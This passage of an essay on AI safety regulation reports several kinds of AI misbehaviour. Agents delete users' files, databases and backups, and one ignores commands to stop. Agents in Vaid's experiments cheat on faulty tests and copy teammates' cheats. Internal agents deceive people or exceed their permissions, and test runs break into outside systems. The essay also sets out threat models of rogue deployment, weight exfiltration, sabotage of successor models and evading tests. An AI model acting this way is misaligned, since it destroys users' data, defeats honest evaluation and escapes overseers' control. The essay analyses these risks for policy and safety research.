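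Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. O'Keefe thinks blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor already allow exceptions, the dispute is over how many exceptions there are.

Biological weapons are the most important test of how much risk comes from the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about making pathogens was already online and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing the organism safely and spreading it. To guarantee that a model gave no help, developers would have to make it refuse all questions about bioengineering. But Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give an expert meaningful help with dangerous research, and that it can no longer be sure this is true of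 its current models. Laboratories and search engines did not change much in that time, so most of the added risk must come from the models' greater capabilities.

This supports O'Keefe's position. Whether a dangerous ability leads to harm still depends on who uses it and what equipment they have, but every product that uses the model includes the ability. It makes sense for the developer to guard such an ability once, instead of relying on thousands of integrators to do so. However, a filter that runs alongside the model offers this protection only while the developer hosts the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

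### Agents with permission to delete

Agents can cause harm even when the user's request is innocent. People connect the OpenClaw agent to their own accounts and files. Atherton records that when Summer Yue, the Meta safety director, used it in February 2026, it reportedly tried to delete Yue's emails and kept going despite commands to stop. This case suggests that professional knowledge of AI safety is not enough to protect a user, though a single report can't establish how often agents ignore such commands.

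A model may misinterpret a typed command to stop, but cutting off its access to the mailbox works even then. A user can also let an agent read and sort messages without letting it delete them, and the agent's maker can add a confirmation step that the model cannot skip. The developer of the underlying model can train it to obey commands to stop, but may not know that somebody has connected it to an inbox.

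Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 contains several similar failures:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while organising a desktop.
- Google's Antigravity reportedly deleted a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear temporary files.
- An agent in the coding tool Cursor reportedly deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS during work on a test version.
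- A Claude Code agent reportedly deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, including its database and the snapshots of it.

All of these users had asked for routine work, and the mistakes were damaging because the agents had permission to delete things. The last case also shows why backups should be kept where the agent can't reach them.

Atherton separates these failures from deliberate misuse of agents, such as harmful add-ons for OpenClaw that reportedly stole users' credentials. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The operator of an add-on store can remove a malicious add-on, but that doesn't prevent harm from a non-malicious agent with too much access.

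### Cheating that spreads between agents

People increasingly run agents in teams, where the agents read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, that tested whether bad behaviour can spread this way. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose favourable results afterwards.

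The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. An agent cheated if it broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether it had passed.

The main results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

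| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team whose record was still empty | 33% |
| In a team whose record held only honest work | 4% |
| In a team whose record held an accepted cheat | 94% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The surprising 33 per cent came from one sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

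Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop agents that saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat. Approval did matter, because agents copied an identical cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted. But even a rejected cheat showed them a method that worked when every honest solution had failed.

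Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted in each one an agent that always cheated. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. The gap between 44 and 2 per cent is weaker evidence of influence than the experiments with the shared record because, apart from planting the one cheater in each network, Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours. The rise from round to round still looks much more like an outbreak than the GPT-4o fault did, because OpenAI sent that fault to everyone in a single update.

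How long the habit lasts is less clear. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. In another experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. Most of that difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

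The choice of model made a large difference. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The results give some support to both sides of the argument about safety and models, because behaviour depended on both the model and what its teammates had done.

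Vaid planted most of the first cheats in this experiment, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The experiment demonstrates that cheating can spread between agents without any change to their weights, but it does not show how often this happens in companies that use agents.

A developer that tested Luna only on its own would have seen a cheating rate of 7 per cent and could have missed the much higher rate in teams. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during tests before release. Once a team of agents is working, the people who run it can also correct faulty tests and keep rejected work out of the shared record instead of just labelling it. Warnings from honest agents also helped if they came early. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody gave a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat had been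 accepted into the shared record, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning.

### Changes to a model after testing

Vaid's agents behaved differently because of what they read. People can also change a released model itself or what it can access, as developers do with every update.

Integrators can fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, perhaps so that it answers customers in a company's style. This changes the weights, so the developer tested a slightly different model from the one that customers use. The effects may also go beyond the subject of the new examples. Vaid cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks went on to cheat on unrelated ones, so an integrator needs to repeat general safety tests as well as check the new skill. A developer that hosts the model can require those tests or run them itself, but when the weights are public,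 only the person who did the training may know that the new version exists.

Giving a model new tools can make it more dangerous without further training. A chatbot that misunderstands a question about a database gives bad advice, which the user may notice and ignore. If the same model has access to the database, it can delete the database because of the same misunderstanding. In the formula for expected harm, the severity rises while the failure rate stays the same.

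No developer can test every setup in advance. If an integrator can switch each of 20 tools on or off, there are 2^20, or more than a million, possible combinations. The integrator needs to test only the combination it sells. But people who set up an agent like OpenClaw for themselves often choose their own accounts and add-ons, so they may be the first to try a particular combination, on their own email and files.

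## Risks inside AI companies before public release

The first users of a new frontier model are usually the staff of the company that trained it and the AI agents they run. If something goes badly wrong at that stage, checks made just before public release come too late. METR's January 2025 argument, which is based on this point, remains the best case against treating release as the main source of AI risk.

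### Theft, insiders and unintended goals

A powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer is still the only one that has it. Carmakers run crash tests and toymakers check for choking hazards before sale, and METR accepts that this timing suits products whose main danger is to the customer.

One danger is that someone could steal a model by copying its weights, then run it without the developer's filters. Safety tests measure how a model behaves, so passing them does not protect the weights from theft. METR adds that training a model is harder to reverse than using it. A company can end the risks of public or internal use by shutting off access, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company stores them.

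Employees could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. They may have less restricted tools than the public, and if they use the model for weeks before testing starts, the tests can't undo any misuse that has already happened. METR also thinks the public would not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use such powerful systems, so it is concerned about company leaders as well as junior staff who break the rules. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a precedent from pathogen research, if the FBI was right that a trusted army scientist sent them.

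Finally, a model may pursue goals that nobody meant to give it. METR imagines an internal agent sabotaging AI research, copying its weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuading people to help it. Some of this could happen during training, before the company has a finished model to test.

METR points to pathogen and nuclear security because of these dangers. It asks for comparable protection only for models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons, which would exempt most AI products.

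Much of METR's objection concerns when companies run their tests. If a company tests for dangerous abilities before giving its staff wide access, as METR recommends, it can use the results to decide who may use the model and for what. No test prevents theft, whenever it is run. METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary and prevents many harms, such as outsiders using a model for cybercrime, but argues that it isn't enough. METR's 2025 argument was largely a forecast, and METR gave no real cases of theft, insider misuse or sabotage by a model.

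### Delaying release while internal use continues

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), by an author at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that companies and governments may be making the world less safe by holding back finished models.

The argument begins with a simplified account of how an AI system might seize power. A company uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it is both able and inclined to. Otherwise, the company uses it to help build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

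In this account the takeover happens after release, but intervening only at release may be too late, because the earlier model will already have shaped its successor's goals. A successor capable of taking over might also behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape. Competition would push the company to release such a useful product. The author therefore wants governments and companies to intervene earlier, when a model starts doing AI research inside the company. The same reasoning applies to a model that serves a small group of people who want to seize power.

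Holding back release has its own drawbacks if internal work continues. The public has less time to understand what is coming, and power concentrates in the few companies with the best models. Outside safety researchers also have to study weaker systems than the ones that worry them.

A simple calculation shows how the gap could grow. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the computing power used for training triples in a year and training methods become three times as efficient, which together amount to a ninefold increase in effective scale. If released models lag internal ones by t years, then:

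gap in effective scale = 9^t

A four-month lag gives a gap in effective scale of 9^(1/3), or about 2.1 times. If AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings what two years used to, effective scale grows by 9 × 9 = 81 times a year, and the same lag gives a gap of 81^(1/3), or about 4.3 times. A delay of fixed length therefore matters more as research speeds up, though this doesn't mean that the internal models would be four times as capable, because effective scale isn't the same as ability.

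The author's main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April with a 244-page report on its abilities and tests. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a policy centre at the University of Maryland, recounts that Anthropic limited access to selected partners so that defenders could prepare for attacks by similar models. Four months after internal use began, Anthropic still had not released Mythos to the public. The author doubts that the model posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, and tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

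In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model, called Model 2. Its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions and said the improvement was smaller than the jump to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so a rule that applies only at public release would not have covered it, however widely the company used it internally.

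According to the AI Futures post, delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term, since criminals can't use a model they don't have. The effect over the next one to five years is unclear, because early release also helps defenders and teaches everyone what the risks are. After that, the post says, delay is probably harmful. Biological weapons may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, though training a model to refuse dangerous biology requests hinders defenders less than similar refusals do in cybersecurity. According to the post, the biggest drawback of early release is that rival companies can use the released model to speed up their own AI research.

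These doubts limit the argument more for some models than for others. Delaying a model that mainly helps hackers gives defenders time to repair software. But if a model could help an amateur cause a pandemic, the near term might be the only period that matters, because nobody can undo a pandemic. The author also accepts delay only if the company slows development and internal use as well. For models close to automating AI research, the author would go further and have companies release them before using them for that research, which reverses the usual order.

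### Evidence from inside the companies

METR has since gained access to the kind of evidence its argument lacked. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. The central question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

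METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the agents to become substantially better at this in the coming months.

The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete it or appear to have completed it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. METR also found gaps in the companies' monitoring of their own agents.

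This is good evidence that internal agents misbehave, but much weaker evidence that they are trying to gain control. An agent that cheats on a programming task is, if anything, trying to finish the task. Cheating can still be dangerous if the task is to check the next model for faults.

Some misbehaviour during testing has already affected outsiders. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins, but the review missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins.

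In all four cases, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The Beijing SARS accident of 2004 probably began with a similar untested assumption. An AI company can make this kind of mistake even if its model has no hidden goals.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes these incidents and the earlier break-ins to poor operational security and to models that reasoned their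 way towards convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

The rate of nine in 43, about 21 per cent, does not apply to the public, because the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. They did this to measure what the model was able to do. METR's argument is strongest for such tests, because they can expose outsiders to a less restricted model than any customer gets.

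In August 2026, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those with aims or habits their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

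This is only partly reassuring, because if weak capabilities are the main protection, the risk can rise with each new model even when the company's precautions stay the same. Similarly, a laboratory whose doors don't seal is safe while its virus rarely infects people, but not once it starts work on a more infectious strain. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions.

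Anthropic's August report described signs that its models' ability to automate AI research and development was accelerating, according to Axios. That could speed up technical progress but also help people who want to misuse it.

Speed matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "automated R&D", at which the company thinks much stronger precautions are necessary. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also considers it crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to increase further. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning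 threshold.

Outsiders can't settle the question from public evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Researchers at both organisations had the full evidence and were still very uncertain how to interpret it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also becoming harder across the field. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

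Company estimates of low risk have also needed correction. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low".

### Laboratory-style rules for AI companies

Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023, with AI safety levels modelled on biosafety levels. A more dangerous model would need stricter precautions, just as a more dangerous organism does. At first, a level could refer either to a model or to its safeguards. Since October 2024 it has referred only to the safeguards, just as biologists assign biosafety levels to laboratories and separate risk groups to organisms.

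The levels now have a smaller role, but the July 2026 version still uses them to describe precautions already in place. The main example is the third level, ASL-3, which combines filters on dangerous requests, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security for the weights. For future models, Anthropic has dropped fixed lists of controls as too rigid and now prefers that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe.

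This flexibility makes compliance harder to check. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has two sets of self-closing doors, but two experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges this problem. It also no longer promises to meet its own strictest recommendations regardless of what rivals do, because it thinks careful developers would fall behind and careless ones would set the pace of development. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A university, by contrast, can't work with SARS at a lower biosafety level just because a competitor does.

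Anthropic's policy on internal use has become more demanding. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering any unreleased model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. This includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The public learned of Model 2 through one of these reports. If a model that must be covered appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising the danger to publish an analysis, but staff can use the model in the meantime. The policy is also voluntary.

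California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, made some of this compulsory when it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

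Several of the law's requirements apply before release. In its plan, the developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff, and how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively inside the company. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

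As written, these duties cover much of what METR worried about in 2025, but their effect depends heavily on the developer, which writes its own plan and can start using a model without anyone's approval. The public can't check the summaries because they are confidential. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published plan, but that is a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions.

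The AI Futures author lists SB 53 among the laws that might delay public release, because it requires a large developer to publish a report on a new model's risks before releasing it. The law also imposes duties on internal use, but these require the developer to account for internal risks without making it delay that use. A developer in a hurry could therefore keep using a model internally while it prepares the public report.

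Outside assessors may be able to check what companies write about themselves. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks.

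Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. It can redact information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data and the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is a clear improvement on the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked. Anthropic's redaction rights are also narrower than for the November assessment of research speed, from which it could redact anything that wasn't public.

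In October Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

The assessors have less power than the bank inspectors they are compared to. Bank inspectors work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, whereas these assessors work for private organisations that Anthropic invited in. Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and a designated safety officer still decide whether to develop or use a model. The assessors can embarrass a company by publishing what they find, which may be enough to change its behaviour if it cares about its reputation. The national committee for pathogen research also only advises, but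 the agency it advises can refuse to fund the experiment.

### The reply from the scale of public use

The obvious reply to METR is that public release exposes far more people than internal use does. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees (an invented figure) and 1.2 billion weekly users. That is 240,000 users per employee, so an employee's use would have to cause, on average, 240,000 times as much expected harm as a public user's for the two totals to match.

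Counting people understates internal use, because a few employees can run thousands of agents. Internal failures could also be severe enough to offset much of the difference in user numbers. If an internal agent secretly weakens the next model's safety training, everyone who later uses that model is exposed. Anthropic gives this as a reason for concern about models used within major AI companies, which could influence both how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

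The reply is more convincing for weapons. When Anthropic revised its third safety level in May 2025, it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. That reasoning fits weapons that many amateurs might try to make, but it fits less well if a single government or well-funded group wants the model, because such a thief doesn't need to share it.

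The AI Futures author concedes that a model would need greater abilities to take over from inside a company than after release, when it could reach more computers and more people who might help it. One reader of the post nonetheless guessed that takeover by an internal model was the much greater risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to the reader's view. It describes catastrophic harm from external use, caused by the kinds of misalignment it considers there, as "unlikely compared with internal usage".

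Most of the harms recorded so far are scams, fake sexual images, bad advice to people in distress and deleted files, and public release explains these better than METR's account does. It also better explains weapons misuse by ordinary customers, who need access to the model. METR's account better explains the theft of an unreleased model, a secret attempt by company leaders to gain power, and sabotage of AI research by the models doing the research, because these can all happen without outside customers.

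Sabotage could also turn an internal risk into a public one. If an internal model planted a hidden fault in its successor, releasing the successor would spread the fault to the public. Tests just before release would be the last chance to catch the fault, but the successor might recognise the tests, and the model that planted the fault might have helped to write them.

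## Testing and approval before sale on the drug model

Approval before sale is a rule that a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about its safety and effect. The United States adopted the rule for medicines after a disaster in 1937. The drug maker S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for throat infections, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, recounts that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug, but more than 100 people died. Massengill had tested whether people would like the medicine but had not tested what it would do to them, and OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had much the same gap.

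A 1938 law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and gave the agency 60 days to reject the drug. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials to test whether the drug worked. Congress acted because thalidomide, a sedative taken by pregnant women mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects.

### The route to the pharmacy and its AI counterparts

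A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the results and its plans to the FDA, and may start testing on people after 30 days unless the agency objects. Human trials normally have three phases:

- Phase I gives the drug to about 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for basic toxicity and find a tolerable dose.
- Phase II gives it to as many as several hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and what its common side effects are.
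- Phase III gives it to roughly 300 to 3,000 patients and usually compares them with similar patients who get a dummy pill or an existing treatment.

The FDA then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. Heart damage might be an acceptable risk in a drug for a deadly cancer, but not in one for hay fever. The agency must also agree to the label, which gives the approved use, the dose and the known dangers. Doctors may legally prescribe the drug for other purposes. The FDA keeps collecting reports of harm after approval because trials can miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three.

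Some drugs, such as thalidomide, are useful but too dangerous for ordinary sale. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer. Only registered doctors and pharmacies may supply it, and patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests.

AI developers take similar steps, mostly by choice.

| Step for a drug | Nearest step for an AI model | Main difference |
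|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Tests of dangerous abilities | The developer chooses the tests and the passing mark |
| Trials in growing groups of people | Staged release | A staged release usually has no comparison group |
| Review of benefit and risk for a stated use | The developer's decision to release | A general-purpose model has no single stated use |
| Label | System card (a report on a model's abilities and tests) and terms of use | The developer writes both without a regulator's agreement |
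| Restricted distribution | Access for vetted users only | The developer can change the list when it likes |

Anthropic's release of Mythos followed this sequence fairly closely. The company tested the model, published a system card in April and gave access only to partners in the Project Glasswing programme. By June it had released Fable 5, a public version of the newer Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute.

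The limits on thalidomide protect the patient, who therefore has good reason to follow them, while the limits on Mythos protected other people from its users. Anthropic therefore had to judge whether each partner was honest and could prevent its access from being stolen. Unlike a pharmacy, though, a developer can block a single dangerous request and answer the next one. After the government forced the withdrawal of Fable in June, the model returned with safeguards that send requests to weaker models more often, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

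Mythos did not have to pass a review by anyone who could refuse it. Such a review would also have had trouble keeping up with new releases. If the FDA's 180 days had started when Anthropic announced the model, they would have run until early October, about four months after the public got Fable 5.

### Where approval fits frontier AI badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with the regulator's power to refuse approval. Each reinforces the other. A drug company runs trials that it would otherwise skip, because it can't sell the drug without them. It also behaves well in front of the regulator, because it will soon be back with another drug. AI developers also depend on releasing new models, so the incentive to behave well should apply to them too.

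Other conditions of drug approval carry over less well to AI. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model changes when its developer updates it, an integrator fine-tunes it, or somebody connects it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell ask when the changed model counts as a new product that needs its own approval, and whether a report of harm from one version is evidence about another.

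If every major update needed a full 180-day review, the five that GPT-4o had in the year after its launch would have taken 900 days to review one after another. Exempting small changes, as drug regulators do for minor changes in manufacturing, could reduce the delay. But if developers decided which changes were minor, the April 2025 update that caused the trouble might have been exempt, because OpenAI had expected it to be subtle.

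The harms of AI are also harder to list than those of drugs. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and its probability. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell distinguish harms that people can name but can't assign a probability to from harms that nobody has yet imagined. They compare the problem to the stress tests that American financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Developers who test AI models for weaknesses are likewise limited to the harms they think to test for.

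A patient usually bears most of the risk of a drug and can agree to take it, but AI can also harm people who never agreed to its use, such as the victims of voice-cloning scams. Drugs can harm non-users too. Heavy use of an antibiotic breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, and a trial that follows individual patients will mostly miss this. Such risks are more typical of AI. They also cross borders, so Carpenter and Ezell think that agreement between countries matters far more for AI than for drugs.

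Approval before sale can also come too late, because a model that never reaches the market can still be worth stealing, unlike most failed drugs. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, or for operating the data centres that house dangerous models. This would address METR's objection about risks before release, but the system would be much more intrusive.

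Approval also depends on extensive supervision. The United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of indicators every quarter. AI developers are under no comparable supervision. Even the FDA struggles to supervise drugs once they are on sale. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and it began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on the market. The power to refuse products before sale came later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulation could follow a similar path, starting with registration, incident reporting and common testing methods. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that governments may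 be able to detect it, which would help with enforcement. Competition between countries does not always weaken regulation, since Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States and moved towards the American ones.

They acknowledge that with this gradual approach, the first serious lesson could come from a catastrophe. Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Reporting has started, since California now requires frontier developers to publish safety plans. But the tests that an approval decision would rely on may be getting less informative, as Anthropic found when it assessed Model 2.

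### Approval as a way to get evidence

One argument for approval is that it makes companies produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise have. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes this case in a memo based on a meeting of experts on drugs and AI, who did not agree on everything. Before the FDA existed, outsiders knew little about what drug companies sold. Approval requirements then made companies pay for research and hand over extensive documentation, which built up a field of expertise. The memo describes approval as potentially the most powerful point to intervene, because companies have the strongest reason to cooperate before they can sell, and regulators' influence drops considerably afterward.

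AI Now also wants evidence of benefit. Regulators can't decide whether a harm is worth accepting without knowing what the product achieves, and AI policy has paid much more attention to safety than to whether the systems work. Regulators could ask a company selling software that reads X-rays to show that patients do better with it. An equivalent test seems difficult to define for a chatbot that people use for homework, medical questions and companionship.

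For that reason the memo recommends drug-style review mainly for particular applications. For the general model, it proposes mandatory documentation, including of the training data, and suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. This division makes sense for most harms, but it works less well for dangerous biological abilities, because products can inherit them from the model even if no regulator would consider those products medical or scientific.

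Doctors and insurers provide a second check on drugs, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for one that the FDA approved too easily, but AI has few such intermediaries. The memo also warns against copying the way the FDA is funded, partly through fees from the companies it reviews, because this gives those companies influence over the agency.

*Certified Safe* does propose approval for the general model. It borrows mostly from the way in which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, and starts well before there is anything to sell:

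1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission. It describes the model, predicts how its abilities will grow and agrees to security measures.
2. While training is under way, the regulator and the developer write a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
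4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the legal conditions of use and the safeguards that must stay in place after release.

The proposal lists serious problems with its own approach. A developer might use the model internally without permission. The regulator needs a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments for each, and it has to work fast enough not to hold back American companies. The computing threshold might also cover the wrong models. Tech Policy Press notes that developers can stay just under such a limit, that better methods produce more capable models with the same computing power, and that cheap further training can change what a model does. It suggests using the threshold only as a first screen, then testing for dangerous abilities and considering how widely and in what form the developer will release the model.

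### A trial with 153 beginners

Testing whether a model would help a beginner make a virus takes a laboratory, dozens of volunteers and several months. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run much like a drug trial.

The 153 participants in the trial were recruited around Boston and had very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, both groups worked on the main skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Nobody taught the participants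 how to do these tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, but the gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also tended to get further before failing. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, meaning AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

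The trial was too small for what it found. The number of people needed in each group depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

people per group ≈ 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 8.57 in the formula corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, which would require about 72 people per group, close to the number they recruited. But the actual rate without AI was 6.6 per cent, and detecting a doubling to 13.2 per cent would take about 350 per group. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore rules out a very large effect on these beginners, but the trial would probably have missed a doubling of their chances.

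Even so, the study measured how much people achieved with AI beyond what they would have achieved without it, which a written test of a model can't do. Drug regulators know the danger of relying on substitute measures. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA often approves drugs based on early signs, such as tumour growth, that stand in for what patients care about, such as survival. Written tests of biological knowledge serve as similar substitutes when evaluating AI. Models were already beating experts on some of these tests, yet the beginners in the study struggled to turn the models' answers into results. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

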